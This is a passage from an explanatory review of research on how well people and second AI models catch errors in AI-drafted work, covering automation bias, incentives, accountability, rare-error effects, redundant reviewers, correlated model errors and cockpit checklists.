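For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. Even on these pairs, which were selected to be clear, they estimated that other researchers would match that researcher's preference only 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. The best AI model matched 60%.

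Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out what the researchers disagreed about. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading or a better-informed colleague could resolve those. Greater care would not settle the 23% in which they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, or the 21% in which they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

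Choosing the better of two proposals differs from finding an error, and these researchers sometimes judged work outside their specialty. Still, much professional review involves similar judgements. Every lawyer would call an invented quotation an error, but lawyers may disagree about whether a real case supports an argument strongly enough to cite, and an AI's bad choice of case can look defensible. If two partners in a firm would disagree about the choice, the firm has no agreed detection rate for such errors, and a reviewer who lets one through can always call it a matter of judgement.

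### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments resembles the job of a professional who checks AI drafts every day and rarely finds a serious mistake. The AI's advice was wrong far more often than a good tool's would be, most sessions were short, and participants knew they were in a study. The results could understate the share of errors that professionals catch, because professionals have more at stake at work, or overstate it, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

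A better experiment would last a year in an ordinary office, such as a law firm. Researchers could plant subtle errors in one of every 100 AI drafts that the firm's reviewers receive, and remove any that remained before a document reached a client. Independent experts should agree on each error and be able to prove it from a source. Some errors should be false statements and others omissions, and some should lie outside the reviewer's specialty. The reviewers would include newcomers and people with long experience. A randomly chosen half of each group would keep drafting without AI, and everyone would take the same unaided test at the start and the end to measure whether their skill had faded.

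A large firm could supply enough reviewers for this experiment. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 60% by the usual statistical standards requires about 80 errors per group, or 8,000 documents per group if one in 100 contains an error. Twenty reviewers who each read 20 short documents a day could read that many in 20 working days. Each group would need more than 20 reviewers, though, so that one careless person doesn't affect the result too much.

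If the experienced reviewers still caught far more errors than the newcomers after twelve months, and did as well as before on the unaided test, an organisation would have good reason to rely on expertise. If their advantage disappeared for omissions, or for errors outside their specialty, the organisation could target automatic checks at those errors. If their detection rate fell along with their unaided scores, hiring more experienced people would only delay the problem.

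## Do incentives and accountability make reviewers more careful?

Experienced people can still skip a check, and the usual remedy is to give them a stronger incentive not to. That should help with a lawyer who files briefs without opening the cited cases. It may do little for a lawyer who opens the right case, expects it to agree with the brief, and misses the sentence that contradicts it. That lawyer believes the check is done, so they see nothing to change in response to a bigger bonus or a threat.

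### Not looking and not seeing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a task that distinguishes these two failures. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, meters and graphs. Each reading stayed visible for only ten seconds after a click, so the researchers knew which readings each participant had looked at.

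In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. They had generally not checked it properly against the other readings. Among participants who had opened everything they needed to check it, only a minority made the mistake. In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people look at the contrary evidence without taking it in, in addition to those who don't check and those who see the evidence but defer to the aid.

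Incentives should work best on reviewers who check too little. Their effect is harder to predict on reviewers who see the evidence and still defer to the AI, because a nervous employee may find it easier to justify following the AI than overruling it.

Simply ordering people to check seems to achieve little. In a second experiment with the flight simulation, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. Of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84 and the second 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Displaying the word "Verify" next to every instruction made no difference. A third group, which also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes, followed 2.59, but this training did not reduce omission errors. Similarly, in a simulated hiring task, information about the system's possible errors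 made people check more, but a reminder of their own responsibility did not.

### Answering for one's decisions

In these experiments, accountability means expecting to justify one's decisions to someone. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviews older research in which accountability made people think in more complex ways and give less weight to what they heard first. This is promising for AI review because the AI's draft is often the first thing a reviewer reads.

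Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability with the flight simulation. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their responses, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for response times or for tracking the target did not bring the same improvement.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. But an aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people constant reminders to check it, unlike a good AI tool.

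Mosier and colleagues (1998) had 25 airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

The experiment doesn't establish that organisations should get people to feel accountable instead of imposing accountability on them, because the researchers assigned only the imposed accountability. Pilots brought the feeling with them or developed it along the way. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more, without either causing the other. A pilot who has just checked everything may also be more inclined to report feeling accountable. And the researchers found the pattern only after the experiment, when they were free to look for differences in many places.

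The lack of an effect from imposed accountability isn't conclusive either, because an experiment with so few pilots could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Airline pilots also answer to employers and regulators at work, so an experimenter could add little further accountability. The same may be true of lawyers and doctors, who could already lose their licences.

Pilots also tended to "remember" cues that matched the automation's output but had never appeared. Someone who misremembers evidence like this can give a sincere and convincing but inaccurate account of a check. A firm that interviews its reviewers should therefore compare their answers with a record of what they opened.

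Hardly anyone has studied how long the effects of accountability last. Wilkins found only two earlier accountability experiments with automation, not counting the pilots, and noted that most accountability experiments were short. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, accountable forecasters did better than the others, and accountability for getting the right answer improved accuracy more than accountability for using good methods. The gap grew over time. Unlike forecasters, though, many reviewers of AI drafts never find out whether they were right.

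### Paying people to be accurate

In *Bias in the Loop*, the largest relevant experiment on pay, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check whether an AI had copied greenhouse gas figures correctly from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Everyone received £1.95, and half could also win £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

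The bonus made no meaningful difference, but it was a weak incentive. Only the top tenth won it, so someone with an average chance of winning could expect just 7.5 pence. Anyone who doubted they could reach the top tenth had no financial reason to try a little harder.

Participants corrected 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Beck and colleagues suspect that participants were already doing their best. If so, a larger prize would not have helped much with errors involving the rules, because people cannot apply a rule they do not understand by concentrating harder.

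Incentive pay and clearer rules both improved performance in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), an experiment with 307 people, half of whom received the incentive. But someone who labels data from scratch has to do some work to give any answer, while a reviewer can accept the AI's answer without checking it.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how that difference can lead even a sensible person to rely on AI too much. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer whenever

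*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − λ / (γ + β)

where *P* is the chance of being right, λ the cost of the effort of working out the answer, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose that a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and thinking is worth 1 penny of effort. Then the last term is about 17 percentage points, and a person who would be right 80% of the time will accept advice from an AI that is right only 63% of the time. Higher stakes shrink this gap but do not close it.

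Holstein and colleagues tested two remedies on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for each image they chose to solve themselves and got right. In the third group, the extra payment was 6 pence, but only for images on which the AI had low confidence.

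| Payment | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus for own work | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, but people worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. The flat bonus made people less accurate, and Holstein and colleagues think some participants were trying to earn the extra payment. They could earn it even when their "own" answer matched the AI's, which was on the screen.

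### Why better AI can make checking more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating careful review costs more as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The paradox arises because employers often cannot see how hard a reviewer has looked, so they pay for accurate results instead. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who does nothing will have nearly perfect results.

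A simple case shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a check costs the reviewer *c* in time and effort, that an error is present with probability *p*, and that a check finds it with probability *d*. The chance that a check catches an error is then *p* × *d*. A reviewer who cares only about money will check if the reward for each caught error is greater than

*c* / (*p* × *d*)

With a cost of $20 and a detection rate of 80%, the results are as follows.

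| Documents with an error | Reward needed per caught error | Checks per caught error | Average cost per document, paying for catches | Average cost per document, paying for correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $250 | 12.5 | $20 | $245 |
| 1% | $2,500 | 125 | $20 | $2,495 |
| 0.1% | $25,000 | 1,250 | $20 | $24,995 |

A $25,000 reward would still cost the organisation an average of only $20 per document, because it would pay the reward once in 1,250 documents. But reviewers could go months without earning anything, and they would be very tempted to insert an error into a document and then pretend to find it.

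Paying for correct results is far more expensive. Checking increases the chance of a correct result by the same *p* × *d*, so the bonus has to be just as large, but the organisation pays it on almost every document. It could recover the money by charging reviewers for the job in advance, though few people would accept such a contract. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in a model of investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay the worker a larger premium not to shirk.

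According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms may respond by delaying the use of better AI, accepting occasional failures, or even preferring a less reliable tool that keeps people alert. Accepting failures is sometimes right. When one document in a thousand is wrong, catching each error costs $25,000 in checking, which is well worth spending to prevent a fatal dose but not a misspelt name.

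The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents contain errors and nobody knows which. Checking them all costs $20,000 and catches eight of the ten. If reviewers knew in advance that all ten were in a particular group of 50, perhaps those in an unusual area of law, they could catch the same eight for $1,000, and the reward needed per catch would fall from $2,500 to $125.

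### Pride and penalties

Professional pride can also motivate reviewers. A reviewer who would be ashamed to sign an unread document has a reason to check it whether or not it contains an error. If avoiding that shame is worth more than $20 to them, they need no bonus, however good the AI becomes. But a reviewer who mainly enjoys catching mistakes will lose interest as mistakes become rare. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative asserts that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it offers no measurements. Whether norms are enough probably depends on whether a profession teaches its members to take pride in checking or in finding errors.

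Many professionals also face penalties for missing errors. A penalty can replace a reward in the calculation and costs the organisation less, but it works only if people expect the error to be discovered. If one missed error in ten is discovered, a $250,000 loss has the same effect as a $25,000 reward. Losing a career can easily cost $250,000, so a lawyer or doctor could have good reason to check even when only one document in a thousand is wrong. By contrast, a $5,000 fine like the one in *Mata*, with the same chance of discovery and no other damage, would justify a $20 check only if at least 5% of documents contained an error.

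*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes such losses in a more general model, in which a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The benefit of checking is still proportional to the AI's error rate, so a better AI gives even a worker who fears failure less reason to check. The model also predicts that a small difference in how well workers detect errors can switch their best choice from one option to another. If real workers behave this way, a manager who expects care to decline gradually may get no warning before it drops.

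Penalties can also backfire. People may hide their errors, as Sagan warned, and reviewers penalized only for missing errors have a reason to object to everything, which slows down the work and teaches colleagues to ignore them.

### When errors are rare

People may miss what they rarely see, even when they have enough reason to look. In 2005 the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task a little like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

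Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people searching for rare targets could still tell images with a target from those without one, but had become less willing to say that a target was there. Several attempts to change this failed, but a short period of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People then did better on rare targets, even without feedback.

Payment can reduce this reluctance. In 2009 Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona varied how often a target appeared and how much people earned for finding it. Detection fell as targets became rarer, but a large enough reward restored it. The drawback is that people who report targets more readily also tend to raise more false alarms.

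People may also have missed some targets because they answered too hastily. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that rarity had little effect on misses when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert and colleagues later found that people still missed many rare targets in more complicated images, even when they could correct themselves.

The best evidence about professionals comes from breast cancer screening. In a study published in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. In the clinic, where cancer is very rare, radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, they missed 12%. Radiologists had more at stake in the clinic, where they believed every image belonged to a waiting patient, so strong incentives had not cancelled out the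 effect of rarity. The comparison isn't perfect, because people may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

Checking an AI draft is only partly like this. A reviewer who compares every quotation with its source does not have to spot a wrong one at a glance, so the rarity of errors should matter less as long as they keep comparing. It should matter more when a reviewer skims a medical note for anything odd.

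### Planting errors

Ordinary random audits give reviewers little reason to check when errors are rare. If 0.1% of documents contain an error and an organisation audits 1% of all documents, it will find only about one missed error per 100,000 documents, even if its reviewers do nothing.

Planted errors help because the organisation knows where they are. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows screeners what they found or missed. If a law firm plants errors in 2% of drafts, on top of the 0.1% that contain natural errors, the reward needed per caught error in the earlier calculation falls from $25,000 to about $1,200.

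Seeing the tool fail may also make reviewers more careful. In the life-support experiments, people who had seen the aid fail in training relied on it less, and Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did.

If the planted errors are always wrong page numbers, reviewers who learn this will look for those, so the firm has to plant omissions and misdescribed cases too. A planted error could also do harm if nobody removes it, so a hospital should plant made-up drug doses only in copies of notes that nobody uses for treatment.

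### Incentives to hurry

Reviewers often have stronger reasons to be quick than to be careful. A reviewer with a target of 40 documents in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If a check that costs $20 also makes the reviewer miss a $40 productivity bonus, the total cost is $60, and every reward in the table has to triple. A deadline has the same effect, because an extra hour on one document leaves less time for the next.

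Billing can encourage or discourage checking. A lawyer who charges by the hour earns money by checking, unless the client refuses to pay for it. Under a fixed fee, each hour of checking reduces the firm's profit.

The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that productivity targets and lack of time turn careful review into routine acceptance. Experimental work supports the general point. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention.

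Extra work can discourage people from reporting errors. In the emissions experiment, participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong marked fewer figures as wrong and let more of the AI's mistakes through. In many offices, whoever finds a problem in a draft also has to fix it. A firm could avoid this by letting reviewers flag an error with one click and having someone else correct it.

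Accountability to a manager may not solve the conflict. Wilkins cites a review that found accountability works best when people do not know their audience. Most employees know who their manager is, and if the manager mainly asks why a brief is late, they will learn to prepare for that question.

### The missing field experiment

Nobody appears to have tested these incentives on professionals who regularly review AI drafts for work. A law firm or hospital group could test them by randomly assigning reviewers to their usual conditions, a bonus for catching planted errors, or short interviews about randomly chosen documents. Half the reviewers in each group could have a lighter workload, to show whether more time helps as much as more pressure.

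The researchers would count missed errors and false objections, and record which sources each reviewer opened. If reviewers with a bonus opened more sources but still missed the same errors, the bonus would have increased effort without improving detection much. The experiment should run for at least a year, since a new bonus may attract attention for a few weeks and then become an expected part of the salary.

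A bonus might make only a modest difference, so the experiment would have to be large. Distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 350 planted errors per group, which means 35,000 documents per group if one in 100 contains an error.

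## Does a second reviewer catch what the first missed?

An organisation can have a second person check the same document instead of paying one reviewer to be more careful. In theory, this greatly reduces the number of missed errors. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of errors, including 80% of those earlier reviewers missed. Then one reviewer misses 20% of errors, two miss 4% and three miss 0.8%.

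These figures depend on the reviewers being independent. Suppose a tenth of the errors look right to everyone, perhaps because every lawyer in the firm misremembers the same rule. Each reviewer can still catch 80% overall by catching eight-ninths of the rest, but a second reviewer helps much less, and a third hardly at all. People may also relax when they know that a colleague will check too. If two independent reviewers each catch only 55% as a result, together they miss 45% of 45%, or about 20% of the errors, which is about as many as one careful reviewer misses.

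| Share of errors missed | One reviewer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each catches 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Each catches 80%, but a tenth of errors look right to everyone | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Independent, but each relaxes from 80% to 55% when sharing the work | 20% | 20% | 9% |

A second reviewer also adds false objections. If two reviewers each independently object to 10% of correct documents, 19% of those documents will get at least one objection, and someone has to resolve those objections.

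A reviewer can have good reason to relax when a colleague is also checking. In Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer stops once the chance of a remaining error falls to a certain level, 0.85% in the earlier example. A second reviewer who trusts the first to have reached that level has no reason to look at all. If the first stops early because a colleague will follow, the second has more to do but still stops at 0.85%. Either way, the review is no more accurate than one reviewer's work would be, though the organisation pays for two.

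### Two people watching one screen

Skitka used the flight simulation with the unreliable aid to test whether a second person helps. The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 solo crews. In each pair, the pilot kept the target centred and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map, but also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

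On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than students working alone on either measure. In the same experiment, reminders to verify had little effect, and only training about automation bias reduced commission errors.

If one student misses 1.85 of six events, or 31%, two independent students should both miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. Skitka found no difference between pairs and solo crews. With 48 crews of each kind, the study would very probably have detected a drop that large, though it could have missed a small one.

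However, the co-pilots were not well placed to help. They had sums to do, watched the same screen as the pilot, and had to speak up because only the pilot could press the buttons. Their role was more like that of a law partner who glances at an associate's brief between meetings than that of a colleague who checks the brief against its sources. Skitka also cites a 1989 experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. In groups of three, they made more than twice as many errors as when they worked alone.

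In a parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center, professional pilots also made automation errors when they flew in crews of two. But no pilots flew alone for comparison, so we can't tell from that study whether the second pilot prevented any errors. Airlines also train captains and first officers to monitor each other, and the students had no such training.

### When extra guards might backfire

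After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people called for more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that this could make the plants less secure. He gave three reasons. The first is common-mode failure, since any new guard might be working with the attackers, and one traitor can defeat the whole force. The second is social shirking, in which guards do less because they expect others to do the work. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks, which cancels out the extra protection.

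A law firm could lose the benefit of hiring second reviewers if it then let its AI tool draft the most difficult briefs. If the second reviewers cut the share of missed errors from 20% to 4%, but the new drafts contained five times as many errors, just as many errors would get through as before.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that more guards might still help, and that Sagan's argument depends on how strong these effects are. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder assumptions, in which each extra guard lowers it by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the whole force's effectiveness in each case, assuming the guards are independent and only one needs to succeed.

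| Guards | Everyone loses 15 points per extra guard | Everyone loses 15% | Everyone loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the model in the middle column more plausible than Sagan's, because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think shirking makes everyone useless once there are a handful of guards. The choice of model matters less for an organisation deciding between one reviewer and two, since the second guard helps in all three. A second independent reviewer would be worthless only if shirking were worse than Sagan assumed.

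Extra people can make each person more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought a bigger force would be more likely to stand and fight. A bigger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, which keeps anyone from being alone with something dangerous. Reviewers might also be braver in larger groups. A trainee who thinks a partner has misdescribed a case may keep quiet, but speak up if another trainee has noticed the same thing.

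Bunn added fatigue to Sagan's list of dangers, because some plants seemed to have put more guards on duty by making the existing ones work longer hours. A firm would make the same mistake if it introduced second reviews by giving each reviewer twice as many documents in the same working day.

In *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a computer simulation of a security system supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode failure made extra guards backfire. Shirking wasted some of their effort and made common-mode failure worse. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to common-mode failure. Because these results follow from the simulation's assumptions, they can't establish how much real guards shirk.

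To find that out, Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that plants already use to test their guards. He noted that guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk, which is a weakness of this method. Organisations that review documents can avoid this problem by planting errors in ordinary work. They could send some of these errors to one reviewer and the rest to two, and compare how many get through.

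### A second look that confirmed nothing

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Both pilots had looked at the helicopters before the attack, but the second pilot did not correct the first pilot's mistake.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for the US Congress, describes how two fighter pilots each flew past Black Hawk helicopters once, at a speed and distance that made it unlikely they would see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi aircraft. The other pilot could not positively identify them but did not tell the leader. The crew of a radar plane knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the fighter pilots either.

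A second signature on a brief might mean that the second reviewer read every cited case, or that they skimmed the brief and assumed the first reviewer had read the cases. The firm could tell the difference if each reviewer had to record what they checked and what they couldn't confirm.

### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before one gives it to a patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second. A nurse who asks "That's five milligrams, isn't it?" has already suggested the answer. Such checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

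*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have stopped at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not notice the mistake.

Some evidence suggests that double checks help. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs given after a single check and 2.12 after a double check. On those figures, the second nurse stopped about 29% of the errors that would otherwise have reached a patient, far below 80%. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically, but in a hospital that gives a million doses a year, it would mean 860 fewer errors, some of which could be serious.

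### What makes a second check independent

Two reviewers are likely to miss the same error if the same thing, such as an AI's summary of a court decision, misleads them both. The second reviewer should therefore read the decision itself. If both use the same citation checker, they will miss whatever it misses, so one of them should use a different tool or search by hand.

The second reviewer should also reach a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. The nursing review recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. Finally, it helps if the second reviewer has a motive to find fault. A colleague may prefer to agree and finish sooner, whereas opposing counsel benefits from finding errors in a brief but sees it only after the firm has filed it.

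A check that works differently can reduce misses more than another good reviewer. Suppose again that a tenth of errors look right to everyone, so that two reviewers who each catch 80% of all errors together miss 11.1%. A third reviewer like them reduces that only to 10.1%. If the organisation instead adds a check that finds half of the errors that fool everyone and no others, that check catches only 5% of all errors but cuts the misses to 6.1%. For AI-written medical notes, comparing the note with the recording could be such a check, because it can expose an unfounded "no masses found" that every reviewing doctor would accept. Organisations should therefore judge a second check by how many errors it finds that the first one missed.

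A second reviewer who checks the work independently, starting from the original sources, may need as long as the first did. A hospital might therefore reserve such checks for drug doses, and a law firm might reserve them for the cases a brief depends on.

### Using one AI model to check another

A second AI model is much cheaper than a second lawyer and doesn't get bored. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

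Software engineers have studied a similar problem, whether programs written separately fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 programs that passed an initial test and ran each on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

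Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in all three programming languages.

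Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for single programs to 131 when Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 per million, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one program that a longer initial test might have rejected. In a test of twelve models on 224 problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found that mixing models helps somewhat but leaves many shared failures.

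Models share errors outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked their shared mistakes as correct, which distorted the results.

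Newer models have not solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

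*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20% and ρ at 0.56, two reviewers together miss about 13% of the errors, not 4%.

The errors of small, freely available models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent information, by Hossain and colleagues' measure. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because models that are often wrong can outvote better ones even when their errors are independent. A weak but different model may be more useful when a single objection is enough to make a person look again, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

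People seem to judge more independently of each other than models do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges, and when all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. On the same measure, human judges were worth between four and six independent judges. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable.

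In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o. Because models learn from human writing, they may also share mistakes with the people who check them. In forecasts made before ChatGPT's release, humans tended to err on the same topics as the models, although Spiro could compare only five topics.

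In most of these tests, models chose an answer rather than checking a document. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) came closer to real review. An AI model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. Two separate reviews by the same model found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 85, or 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come mostly from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The counts are rough because the study used software to match reviewers' comments to the planted errors.

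The two reviewers in the mixed pair missed 65 errors, far more than their results would suggest. The Claude reviewer found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found, for a total of 85. Biologists use a similar overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If the two catches are independent, the total is roughly the first catch times the second, divided by the overlap. For Song's reviewers, that gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, so an organisation using this method would think only 17 remained. The estimate is too low because some errors were hard for both models to find, so their reviews were not independent.

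*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to use AI reviewers despite their shared errors. It measures how often a panel of models approves the same false claims, and when that risk is high, it checks the approved claims against evidence. A law firm could apply the same rule to descriptions of court decisions by having a person read the decision even when every model has approved the description.

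## Checklists and monitoring in airline cockpits

Airline pilots have as strong a reason to catch errors as anyone, because they are on the aircraft. They are also highly trained, work in pairs, and go through written checklists on every flight. If skill, incentives and a second reviewer were enough to make people reliable, an observer in the cockpit should see very few errors get past both pilots.

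### How the checks work

Histories of the checklist usually start with the crash of the Model 299, a prototype Boeing bomber, on 30 October 1935. The plane went down just after take-off in Ohio because its experienced crew had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. The US Army then gave its pilots written lists so that they would not have to rely on memory.

In an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors, and the captain and first officer usually swap these roles between flights. The monitoring pilot typically reads out each checklist item (the "challenge"). For "landing gear", the flying pilot looks at the indicator and responds "down, three green", meaning that three green lights show the wheels are locked in place. The monitoring pilot then checks the lights too.

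Aviation Week's *'Do-Verify' vs. 'Challenge-Do-Verify'* names the two main types of routine checklist. With challenge-do-verify, pilots set each item when they reach it on the list. With do-verify, they first set everything from memory in a fixed order, called a flow, and then use the list to check the most critical items. Do-verify gives them two chances to get an item right, provided they carry out both steps.

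The monitoring pilot must also track the aircraft's position, its systems and what the other pilot is doing. Burian's *Flight Path Monitoring* (2016) gives the example of a heading change. The flying pilot turns a knob to the new heading, then both pilots verify the number, check that the autopilot is in the right mode and watch the instruments to confirm the turn. Airlines used to call the second person the "pilot not flying". The FAA, the US aviation regulator, preferred "pilot monitoring" in its guidance to airlines, *AC 120-71A* (2003), because research and accidents had shown how much depends on monitoring.

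### Sixty flights from the jump seat

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study, covers 60 ordinary flights at three airlines in two countries. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and noted every deviation from the airline's procedures, however small. He recorded 899: 194 in the use of checklists, 391 in monitoring and 314 in operating the aircraft. The average was 15 per flight, but one flight had only one and another had 38.

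Somebody corrected 161 of the deviations, or 18%. That figure slightly overstates how well the crews did, because it includes 17 deviations that air traffic controllers caught and 11 that Berman pointed out. The pilots themselves corrected 129, about 14% of all deviations. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a case in which a first officer swapped the digits of a heading while the captain was busy steering onto the runway. Neither pilot noticed, and Berman spoke up because the aircraft might have turned towards other traffic.

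The share corrected depended heavily on the type of deviation.

| Deviation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Checklist answer given without a proper look | 43 | 7 (16%) |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 (6%) |
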